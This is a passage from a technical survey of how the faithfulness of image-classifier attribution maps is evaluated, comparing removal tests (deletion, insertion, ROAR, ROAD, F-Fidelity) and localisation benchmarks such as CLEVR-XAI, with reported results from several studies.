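| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With attention masking, the best method scored 0.336 and random order 0.512, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals are far apart. With black patches, the best method scored 0.346 and random order 0.355, their intervals overlap, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. Someone who saw only the black-patch results would conclude that none of the maps contains useful information about the model.

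A patch at −10 and a patch at the scan's lowest value both hide the tissue behind a uniform dark area, so they remove the same information. Yet random removal scored 0.355 with the first and 0.476 with the second. The additional drop must come from damage caused by a brightness that never occurs in real scans. The scores with patches at −10 are also all close to one third, the average probability per class in a three-class model whose output no longer depends on the scan. A few such patches may be enough to bring the model close to that state, whichever parts of the scan they cover.

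Poolpol and colleagues' results support only a weaker version of their claim that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the replacement. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the first two places under all four schemes, with a difference of at most 0.01 between them, and HiResCAM came last among the methods each time. The distance from random order changed most. Their statement that fixed values make all methods look similar to random also fits black patches much better than white ones, for which every method beat random order. The lower places deserve some caution because the paper gives GMAR a score of 0.412 under attention masking in one table and about 0.445 in another.

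Gradient methods produce a separate map for each class, whereas attention weights are the same for every class. This gives gradient methods an advantage on the deletion score, which measures one class's probability. In another experiment, Poolpol and colleagues compensated for this by building class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods, averaging the maps for the three classes and using absolute gradients.

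Under attention masking, making the methods class-agnostic raised the deletion score of Grad-CAM from 0.336 to 0.475 and that of gradient attention rollout from 0.336 to 0.409. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413, so the two gradient methods lost their lead. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the lead came from knowing the class. This is plausible, but the conversion also introduced absolute values, which could themselves have made Grad-CAM worse. For GMAR and Grad-SAM, the class-agnostic versions scored about the same as the originals.

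The study covers one task and one model, which classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues reply that faithfulness concerns what the model does, whether or not its predictions are right. That fits the definition, but a more accurate model might respond differently to damaged scans, so the effects may differ in size. The wider gap under attention masking also does not prove that its scores are more accurate. The better argument for attention masking is that it introduces no foreign brightness values, although a model may still respond oddly to a scan with missing patches.

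### Comparing with random order

Without the random row in that table, a reader could have thought that the scores of 0.346 with black patches and 0.336 with attention masking showed nearly equal success. Samek and colleagues included a random order in their first experiments, and on one collection of photographs the gradient did worse than random. They suggest that these photographs differed too much from the network's training data for its gradients to be meaningful.

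Insertion scores can be just as misleading on their own. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, with an accuracy of 99.52 per cent. On 200 test images, the network's Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps had insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925, close to the maximum of 1. Restoring the pixels in random order scored 0.902, so the maps improved on chance by at most 0.03.

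On deletion, the maps scored 0.356 and 0.340, and random order scored 0.225. Lower is better, so removing random pixels hurt the prediction more than removing the pixels that the maps ranked highest. Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of each picture and shows symptoms all over, so the model can still identify the disease from the rest of the leaf after a compact region is removed. They consider insertion the more informative score for such images.

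Their data suggest another explanation. The network's accuracy stayed above 90 per cent for all but the most severe blur, but the strongest noise reduced it to about 20 per cent. If the random control removed single pixels, it scattered noise-like specks across the leaf, whereas removal guided by a Grad-CAM map takes out one connected area. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random order to a comparison of attribution methods and concluded that isolating pixels contributes to the drop, along with losing their information. A fairer control would remove random regions as large and compact as those the map selects.

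The two random scores in the plant study, 0.225 and 0.902, are so far apart that Mandal and colleagues almost certainly used different replacement values for the two tests. If both tests use the same replacement, random deletion and random insertion produce the same kind of images, with a random share of the pixels intact, so their scores should be nearly equal. In the breast MRI study with attention masking, they were 0.512 and 0.505. In the plant study, the insertion test started from a blurred image, which the network could probably still classify fairly well before the test restored any pixels.

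Removing features in random order shows the score an uninformative map would achieve. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends adding an order found by brute-force search, which shows the best score any map could achieve. Four patches have only 24 possible orders, so all of them can be tried, but the 196 patches of a typical vision transformer require a step-by-step search that each time removes the patch that lowers the output most. The resulting order is subject to all the problems of damaged images, so it is a limit for the score and not a correct map.

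### How the removal order and the replacement interact

The choice between MoRF and LeRF can reverse a ranking, and so can the choice of replacement. Blücher and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients, LRP and the gradient using two replacements: content from a random training image, and inpainting by a diffusion model, an image generator that fills the gap to match its surroundings. They found these rankings:

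| Place | Training image, MoRF | Training image, LeRF | Diffusion, MoRF | Diffusion, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Gradient | Gradient | LRP |
| 3 | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |

Integrated Gradients ranks either first or last. Changing only the order or only the replacement switches it between the two, and changing both restores the original ranking. A paper that introduces a new method and reports only one of these four columns could therefore reach a conclusion that another column contradicts.

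Blücher and colleagues compare replacements by removing patches at random and measuring the area under the curve for the original class, which they call the reference out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score. A high score means that the network still recognises the class in heavily altered images, which they take as a sign that these images are reliable inputs. The score is identical to the random control in a removal test. It varied most with the choice of replacement (interquartile range 0.188), followed by the number of patches (0.074), the model (0.055) and the shape of the patches (0.037).

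One weakness of the R-OMS score as a measure of reliability is that a high score can mean either that the replacement does little damage or that it removes little information. A replacement that left every patch unchanged would get the highest possible score, and inpainting that redraws a removed dog would also score well.

The score is more convincing as an explanation of why MoRF and LeRF disagree. Let R be the area under the random curve, with outputs between 0 and 1. Under MoRF, a good map should score below R, so it can beat random order by at most R. Under LeRF, it should score above R, so it can beat random order by at most 1 − R. If the replacement is very damaging and R is 0.2, every MoRF curve falls steeply and the methods can differ only slightly, while LeRF leaves a range of 0.8. If R is 0.8, the reverse is true. The black patches in the breast MRI study fit this pattern, since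 they lowered the random score and made it hard to distinguish the maps by deletion.

As a remedy, Blücher and colleagues propose using both orders and measuring the gap between their curves. They call this the symmetric relevance gain, and it is essentially the degradation score. The available ranges R and 1 − R add up to 1 for any replacement. A random order scores zero on average, because removing patches from either end of a random list has the same expected effect, so the measure already includes a random control. Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings across 40 combinations of replacement, patches and model.

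This is good evidence that the degradation score is less arbitrary than either curve alone. It does not show that the consistent ranking is correct, because a bias shared by all 40 combinations would not make their rankings disagree.

In practice, rankings do not always change so easily. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used black patches by default and found consistent trends with blur, noise and several other replacements. A clear difference between two methods may remain even if the replacement changes their scores a great deal, as it did between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM in the breast MRI study.

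### What a drop in the class score means

The drop in output would still need interpreting even if the replacement did no damage. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) examines a feature that carries no information about the label but helps the model cancel noise. Let the label be z, and let the model receive x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n, where n is noise unrelated to z. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly. Removing x₂ by setting its weight to zero changes the output to z + n. The model then makes errors, so x₂ counts as important under the removal test.

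The paper treats this as a shortcoming of removal tests because x₂ alone is unrelated to the label. However, the result correctly describes the model, which does rely on x₂.

Elisha and colleagues raise a different concern, that the usual scores track only one class's probability. Suppose removing a dog's fur lowers the probability of "husky" from 0.6 to 0.3. The deletion score is the same whether the lost probability goes to another breed of dog or to a sports car, but the fur distinguishes the husky from other dogs only in the first case. For questions such as "why a husky and not a Shih Tzu?", they remove the highlighted pixels and measure how the difference between the two classes' probabilities changes.

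### Maps made to score well

Removal scores are easy to compute, so researchers can also use them to design the methods they later evaluate. Schulz and colleagues chose the settings of their attribution method by searching for the best degradation score, but ran the competing methods with the settings their inventors recommended. The degradation score was also one of the three measures in their comparison, so their method had an advantage on that measure.

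*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more diffuse maps do better on insertion, because a diffuse map restores useful secondary information early. The paper argues for deletion because the test starts from the real image and stays close to it at first, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image. Its own method performed best on deletion. The plant-disease study favoured insertion, the score on which its maps beat random order. Both choices can be reasonably defended, but a researcher who picks the score after seeing the results can nearly always find a favourable one.

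Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores. Both scores depend on sorting, which has no useful gradient, so they replace the sorted order with a smooth approximation during training. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the best competing method scored 0.142 on deletion and 0.638 on insertion. The trained network scored 0.138 and 0.611, and after three further optimisation steps on each test image it reached 0.122 and 0.649. These scores are averages over black, grey and blurred replacements.

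Such a network could score well by finding patterns of pixels that disrupt the classifier but contain no evidence for the class. To reduce this risk, Schinagl and colleagues remove whole regions of varying size during training instead of single pixels, and penalise isolated peaks in the map. They report that their method also does well on tests it was not trained on, but acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for explanation quality and depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Their main comparison has no random-order control, so it does not show how much of each score an uninformative map would have achieved.

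## Retraining the model after removal

In a removal test, performance can drop because information was lost or because the overwritten images are out of distribution, and the test does not separate the two effects. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed training new networks on the overwritten images, so that the overwritten regions are no longer unfamiliar. Many researchers have since used this test, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), to compare attribution methods. However, it measures the accuracy of the new networks, not the original network that the attribution maps explain.

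### How ROAR works

For one attribution method and one removal fraction, the test runs as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Compute its attribution map for every training image and every test image.
3. In each image, overwrite the chosen fraction of pixels, highest scores first, with the average colour of the data set.
4. Train a new network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, on the overwritten training images.
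5. Measure its accuracy on the overwritten test images. A lower accuracy is better, because it means that the map found the pixels the new network needed.

Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 and three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels. They also ran a reversed version that kept the highest-scoring pixels, which distinguished less well between methods. Altogether they made 540 modified data sets and trained five networks on each, a total of 2,700 training runs. Few other researchers have the computing power for this. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods on the small images of CIFAR-10, and left out ImageNet because it would have required too much computation.

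Removing 90 per cent of the pixels at random reduced the original ImageNet network's accuracy to 0.5 per cent, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53 per cent. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a steep fall in accuracy without retraining may come mostly from the damage to the images rather than the loss of useful information. This is plausible, though the retrained network may also have learned to use information that the original ignored.

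### Methods that did no better than chance

As controls, Hooker and colleagues used a random ranking of the pixels and a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. Neither depends on the network. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the retrained networks had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
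| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than both controls. The paper says they did worse than random at every fraction, but in its full results guided backpropagation was slightly better than random on all three data sets when only 10 per cent of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. On Birdsnap, removing the 90 per cent of pixels it ranked highest left an accuracy of 65.02 per cent, almost the same as with intact images.

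This failure comes partly from ranking pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so that pixels with strongly negative scores were removed last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, which ranks pixels by absolute value, the three methods did slightly better than random.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better still. Both compute the gradient g for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages g², and VarGrad takes the variance of g. The two are closely related, since

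average of g² = variance of g + (average of g)²,

and the last term is often small. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seem to remove whole objects, but could not say why they do so or why it helps.

### A test case in which the model uses the "uninformative" features

To check ROAR itself, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label:

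x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with a positive label if z > 0.

The vector a is zero except in its first four places. The noise η is a single random number that affects all the features, and ε is separate noise for each feature. They fitted a linear model by least squares, then removed features according to what they call the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until they began removing the informative features. In their view, only ROAR, which retrains the model, exposed the bad ranking.

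But the original model relies on those 12 features. The weight that least squares gives to feature i is proportional to

aᵢ − c·dᵢ, where c ≈ (a·d)/(d·d).

For the uninformative features aᵢ is zero, so the weight is −c·dᵢ, which is generally not zero. The model uses these features to estimate the shared noise η and subtract it, just as the model f = x₁ − x₂ used its second input to cancel noise. The original model therefore depends on them, but a retrained model can do without them because the four remaining features are enough to cancel the noise. The ranking is thus the worst possible guide to which features carry information about the label, but not to which features the model uses.

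### Two copies of one feature

Redundant features cause the opposite problem, in which a faithful map looks bad. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are identical copies of one measurement, whose sign determines the label, and that x₃ is noise. Both labels are equally common. The original network uses only x₁, so a faithful map is (1, 0, 0). This map ranks x₁ first and leaves x₂ and x₃ tied. The accuracies after removal, in per cent, are:

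| Order of removal | Original network, one feature removed | Retrained network, one removed | Retrained network, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When x₁ is removed, the original network performs at chance, but a retrained network learns to use x₂ and loses no accuracy. After one removal, ROAR therefore cannot distinguish the faithful map from one that ranks the noise first. If the tie between x₂ and x₃ is broken in favor of x₃, ROAR cannot distinguish them after two removals either. The map (0.5, 0.5, 0) is guaranteed the best result, although it wrongly gives half the credit to x₂, which the original network ignores.

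Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a duplicated feature has been removed, and recommend testing several fractions and looking for a sudden drop. This only helps if the map ranks all the copies highly, which a faithful map need not do. They also warn against using ROAR for algorithms that ignore some of their inputs, but exempt deep networks because every feature can contribute to the prediction. This exemption seems too optimistic. If a map faithfully showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow, ROAR would remove the snow. A new network could then learn to recognise the animals, so its accuracy would stay high and the map would appear unfaithful.

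### The shape of the gap

The retrained network can also use the location of the removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so the test covers it in grey. A new network then predicts the side from the position of the grey area and reaches high accuracy, which counts against the map under ROAR.

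They describe this leak in terms of mutual information, I(A; B), which is the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels the test removed, and x′ the overwritten image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. For example, with two equally common classes and half a bit of information, the best possible classifier has an accuracy between 75 and 89 per cent. On the right, I(x′; C | M) is the information the remaining pixels give about the class to someone who already knows the mask, and only this term should count. I(M; C) is the information the mask gives by itself. The subtracted term, I(M; C | x′), is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the overwritten image.

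In the left-or-right example, only background remains, so I(x′; C | M) = 0. The mask determines the class, so I(M; C) = 1 bit. With a grey replacement, the mask is visible in the image, so the subtracted term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. The retrained network can then classify every image correctly, so a perfect map gets the worst possible result. If the replacement completely hid which pixels had been removed, the subtracted term would be 1 bit, the total would be 0, and accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, as it should.

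In the LeRF order, where high accuracy is good, the leak can give a useless map a high score. If a map made the test remove pixels from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other, it would get a perfect score without containing any information about which pixels matter.

The leak is large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values, and it predicted the correct class almost 80 per cent of the time. A network trained on the full images reached about 85 per cent.

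### Hiding the gap instead of retraining

Rong and colleagues' remedy is to fill each gap so that a network can hardly recognise it. Their noisy linear imputation sets every missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

missing pixel = (1/6) · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours).

The weights add up to 1. If some neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages.

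With this replacement, retraining made little difference to the ranking of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped it and called the resulting test ROAD, for RemOve And Debias. They report these rank correlations:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
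| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and about 65 minutes with ROAR, a saving of 99 per cent.

The rankings with and without retraining agree much better than the accuracies do. When half the pixels were removed in the order given by a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, accuracy was 67.5 per cent with retraining and 45.6 per cent without it. The filled images are therefore probably still out of distribution for the original network, though much less so than images filled with a fixed colour, for which the accuracies were 75.0 and 14.7 per cent. On Food 101, the rankings again agreed well, but the new replacement slightly reduced the agreement between MoRF and LeRF when the network was not retrained.

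### An advantage for compact masks

Neighbouring pixels are so similar that a network loses little information when scattered pixels are removed. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured this by applying ROAR to two rankings that contain no information about the model, one based on random pixels and the other on a single random rectangle of the same total area. On photographs of birds, with 10 per cent of the area removed, the retrained networks reached 75.6 per cent accuracy for scattered pixels and 65.9 per cent for the rectangle. With 90 per cent removed, the figures were 62.0 and 5.3 per cent. A method can therefore do far better than the usual random control just by removing connected areas. This may explain much of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which seem to remove whole objects.

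Song and colleagues then tested blurred attribution maps. Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. The comparisons are not independent, since they include the same map at three removal fractions, and some differences were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR result level with those of the best competing methods.

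Song and colleagues use a theorem, the data processing inequality, to show that blurring a map cannot add information about the model. A better ROAR score therefore does not prove that a map is more informative. However, a map can become more accurate without gaining information. For example, reversing the sign of every score preserves all the information but turns the best ranking into the worst. Blurring might make a map more accurate by averaging out errors in the scores. The random rectangle is more convincing evidence of a bias, because it contains no information about the model.

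### Fine-tuning on random masks

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) keep some retraining in *F-Fidelity* but make it independent of the maps. They fine-tune a copy of the original network on images with random pixels or patches removed, up to a fraction β of the input. They use the same copy to evaluate all attribution methods. Because the training masks are random, the copy cannot learn to associate their shapes with the classes.

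The test then removes a random selection from the s highest-scoring features and measures the drop in accuracy. For an input with d features, the number removed is

min(α·s, β·d),

where α is a fraction chosen in advance. With d = 1,000, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the test removes 50 of the top 100 features, but only 100 of the top 400, because the cap applies. The copy therefore never has to classify an input with more missing features than it met in training.

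To compare evaluation measures, Zheng and colleagues took attribution maps and replaced increasing proportions of them with noise. They assumed that a noisier map is a worse one, which gave them a known order. The rank correlations with this order for a ResNet, when the tests removed high-scoring features, were as follows. The signs here are reversed from the paper's, so that 1 means complete agreement:

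| Maps and data | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Partial removal without fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR put the maps in almost exactly the reverse order. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the leak through the mask and possible problems in training. The leak cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary removal also reversed the order without any retraining. Partial removal did as well without fine-tuning in three of the four rows. The exception was Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where fine-tuning clearly helped. Fine-tuning also helped on sensor data from boilers, where it raised the correlation from 0.53 to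 0.86 when the test removed low-scoring features.

These experiments show that F-Fidelity can detect noise added to one method's maps, but not that it ranks different methods correctly, since a method may be wrong without being noisy. Its result also applies to the fine-tuned copy, which may rely on different features from the original. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this mismatch by fine-tuning a language model on masked text before it is used, so the model tested is the one that makes the predictions. Performance did not fall on any of its 16 data sets. This method cannot be used on a model that is already in use and must not be changed.

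### Whether gradients highlight discriminative features

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to test whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones. Their measure, DiffROAR, trains one new network on images that keep only the top k per cent of pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom k per cent:

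DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k per cent − accuracy with the bottom k per cent.

A random ranking scores zero on average, so a negative value means that the pixels with small gradients are more useful for classification.

For small fully connected networks, the gradient scored above zero on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, but no better than random on Fashion-MNIST. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below 40 per cent. The scores were much better for adversarially trained networks, and rose with the strength of the perturbations used in training.

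Taking the difference between two accuracies also partly protects against the leak through the mask. At k = 50 per cent, the two masks are complements, so they reveal the same amount about the class. At smaller fractions they may reveal different amounts, so the leak could have contributed to the negative scores.

Shah and colleagues looked for the cause using images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top or bottom half, chosen at random, and a meaningless pattern in the other half. Their networks classified 99.99 per cent of these images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of the predictions. Yet the gradient highlighted both halves. When the digit was always at the top, the gradient highlighted only the digit. The researchers conclude that the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images. Such a map misleads readers about what decided a particular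 prediction, but it may still correctly describe how the output would respond to a small change in the half containing the pattern.

### Information in the data or reliance of the model

ROAR and DiffROAR measure how useful pixels are to newly trained networks. Shah and colleagues justify this by noting that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers, but when features are redundant, two networks with the same architecture may learn to use different ones. Hooker and colleagues consider it very likely that pixels whose removal lowers accuracy were informative to the original model. A counterexample is an image with two copies of a feature, where the original network used only one copy but accuracy after retraining falls only when both are removed.

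In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained one network to produce maps for a particular classifier and another to find every region that any classifier might use. On ROAR, removing the regions marked by the second network lowered accuracy more, although Phang and colleagues say that its maps may be unsuitable for interpreting a specific classifier.

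| Test | Network whose accuracy counts | What a large drop is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Newly trained | The removed pixels held information about the label that a new network could not recover from the rest of the image or from the mask |
| ROAD | Original | The original network relied on the removed pixels, provided that the filled image is still a reliable input |
| F-Fidelity | Fine-tuned copy | The copy relied on the removed features |

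DiffROAR also measures information in the data, but it compares the highest-ranked pixels with the lowest-ranked ones. A biologist who wants to know which parts of a scan contain signs of a disease could reasonably use ROAR or DiffROAR, if the mask itself leaks little information about the class. An engineer who needs to know why a deployed network failed should use a test on that network, even though the network's response to altered images is less reliable.

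## Image tests in which the important region is known

Removal tests alter the images and retraining tests replace the network, and both changes make the results hard to interpret. A simpler test compares the explanation map with a region marked in advance, without changing the images or the network. The result is evidence about faithfulness only if the network uses that region, and outlining an object in a photograph does not show that the network uses it. Several research groups have therefore built data sets in which a network must use a known region to reach high accuracy, or is at least likely to use it.

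### Scores for hitting an annotated object

The pointing game counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the annotated object, and reports the percentage of hits over many images. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* adds two scores that use more of the map. If all the pixel scores are zero or positive and the object covers K pixels, then

mass accuracy = (sum of the scores inside the object) / (sum of all the scores),

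rank accuracy = (number of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the object) / K.

Suppose an object covers three pixels with scores of 5, 4 and 1, one pixel outside it scores 2, and all others score 0. The highest score is inside the object, so this is a hit in the pointing game. The object's pixels have 10 of the total score of 12, so the mass accuracy is 0.83. The three highest scores are 5, 4 and 2, and two of them are inside the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.67.

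On ordinary photographs, these scores measure plausibility. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the pointing game as a systematic version of judging maps by eye, which is prone to confirmation bias. A faithful map may also have no object to highlight, because image classifiers have predicted a "herd of sheep" for a photograph of empty green hills.

### Training a network to produce better-placed maps

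Localisation scores can rise without clear evidence that the maps have become more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained a second version with an additional objective: the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped slice should match the original map after the same flip or crop. The training did not use the tumour outlines that radiologists had drawn. These are the averages over five splits of the patients:

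| Measure | Ordinary training | With the additional objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Mass accuracy | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores rose, but the new network scored better only on insertion. The old one scored better on deletion, and removing whole regions showed no difference between them. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation should not count as better faithfulness.

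Their results do not show that faithfulness stayed the same, either. The differences in insertion and deletion are smaller than the standard deviation across the five splits. The two columns also describe different networks, which may react differently to damaged images, and the comparison includes no random order to correct for this. The additional objective may even have made the network rely more on the tumour, in which case the higher localisation scores would reflect a real change in the model.

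The results for pituitary tumours show why a faithful map can have a low localisation score. Both networks classified at least 94 per cent of these slices correctly, yet the highest-scoring pixel was inside the tumour in fewer than 13 per cent. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the tumour type in this data set can be predicted from other parts of the slice, because the visible anatomy and the choice of slice differ between types. A faithful map might well highlight those parts, therefore, rather than the tumour.

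### Questions about rendered scenes

To make the relevant region more certain, researchers can arrange photographs of different classes in a grid and compute the map for one class. The scores should fall in the cell that contains that class. In a three-by-three grid, a map with equal scores everywhere would place a ninth of its total in the correct cell. But grids differ from the single photographs the network was trained on, so the test reintroduces the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) point out in *FunnyBirds*. A neighbouring cell may also contain evidence for the class, such as grass when the class is sheep.

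CLEVR-XAI avoids unfamiliar inputs by using images like those the network was trained on. Each image is a computer-generated scene with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface, and comes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The rendering program supplies the exact outline of the sphere. Because the question determines which object matters, a method cannot do well by always highlighting the centre of the picture or every object in it.

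The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that involve comparing or counting objects. The network answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. For those answers, the average scores were:

| Method | Mass on the target object | Rank accuracy for the target | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
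| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The methods ranked in much the same order for complex questions. These scores are upper estimates, because the researchers chose each method's settings by their results on this same benchmark. With a black baseline, for instance, Integrated Gradients reached only 0.27 on both scores for the target. Someone explaining an ordinary network couldn't tune settings this way, because the important region isn't known. One of the three researchers, Samek, co-invented LRP, the method that ranked first.

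It is fairly safe to assume that the network ignores the background, which is the same grey surface in every scene, although objects cast shadows on it. It is less safe to assume that the network uses only the target object. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network has to tell it apart from the other objects, so they may affect the answer too. Integrated Gradients placed 26 per cent of its total score on these other objects, and the outlines cannot show whether this was an error or a correct description of the network.

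The researchers defend the assumption with questions about colour, whose answers depend only on the target object. The attribution maps scored about as well on these questions as on all simple questions, and the researchers take this as evidence that the network focuses on the target. This argument is circular because it relies on the maps to show what the network uses. A more direct test would have been to change the other objects and check whether the network's answer changed.

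The paper presents its ranking as contradicting the 2018 randomisation tests, which guided backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM passed, but the two tests measure different things. In this network the question affects the hidden layers that process the image, so a map can depend on the question and still be insensitive to some of the weights. Grad-CAM's coarse grid is also poorly suited to small objects, and the method's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 on large target objects.

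### Pasted objects

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, directly tested what their networks used. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of ten kinds of object appeared equally often in each of ten kinds of scene, so knowing the object did not help predict the scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

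Removing the object lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, which is chance level for ten classes, but raised the scene network's from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. Replacing the scene with grey lowered the scene network's accuracy to 9.8 per cent and slightly raised the object network's. The object therefore affects the object network's predictions far more than the scene network's, and a good attribution method should reflect this difference.

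Yang and Kim measured this by subtracting the object's average score in the scene network's map from its average score in the object network's map. Grad-CAM had the largest difference among the methods that produce maps. They also checked how often a pasted object had a lower average score in the scene network's map than the part of the scene it covered. Grad-CAM and the gradient did best on this measure, where randomly chosen regions score about 50 per cent.

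Yang and Kim also designed a patch that looks like a dog but leaves the network's outputs almost unchanged. In over 80 per cent of images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the patch a much higher score than the area it covered. Yang and Kim count these cases as errors, but the patch may have little effect because some of its pixels raise the output and others lower it. They used only the positive scores, so a map that correctly recorded both effects would also have failed.

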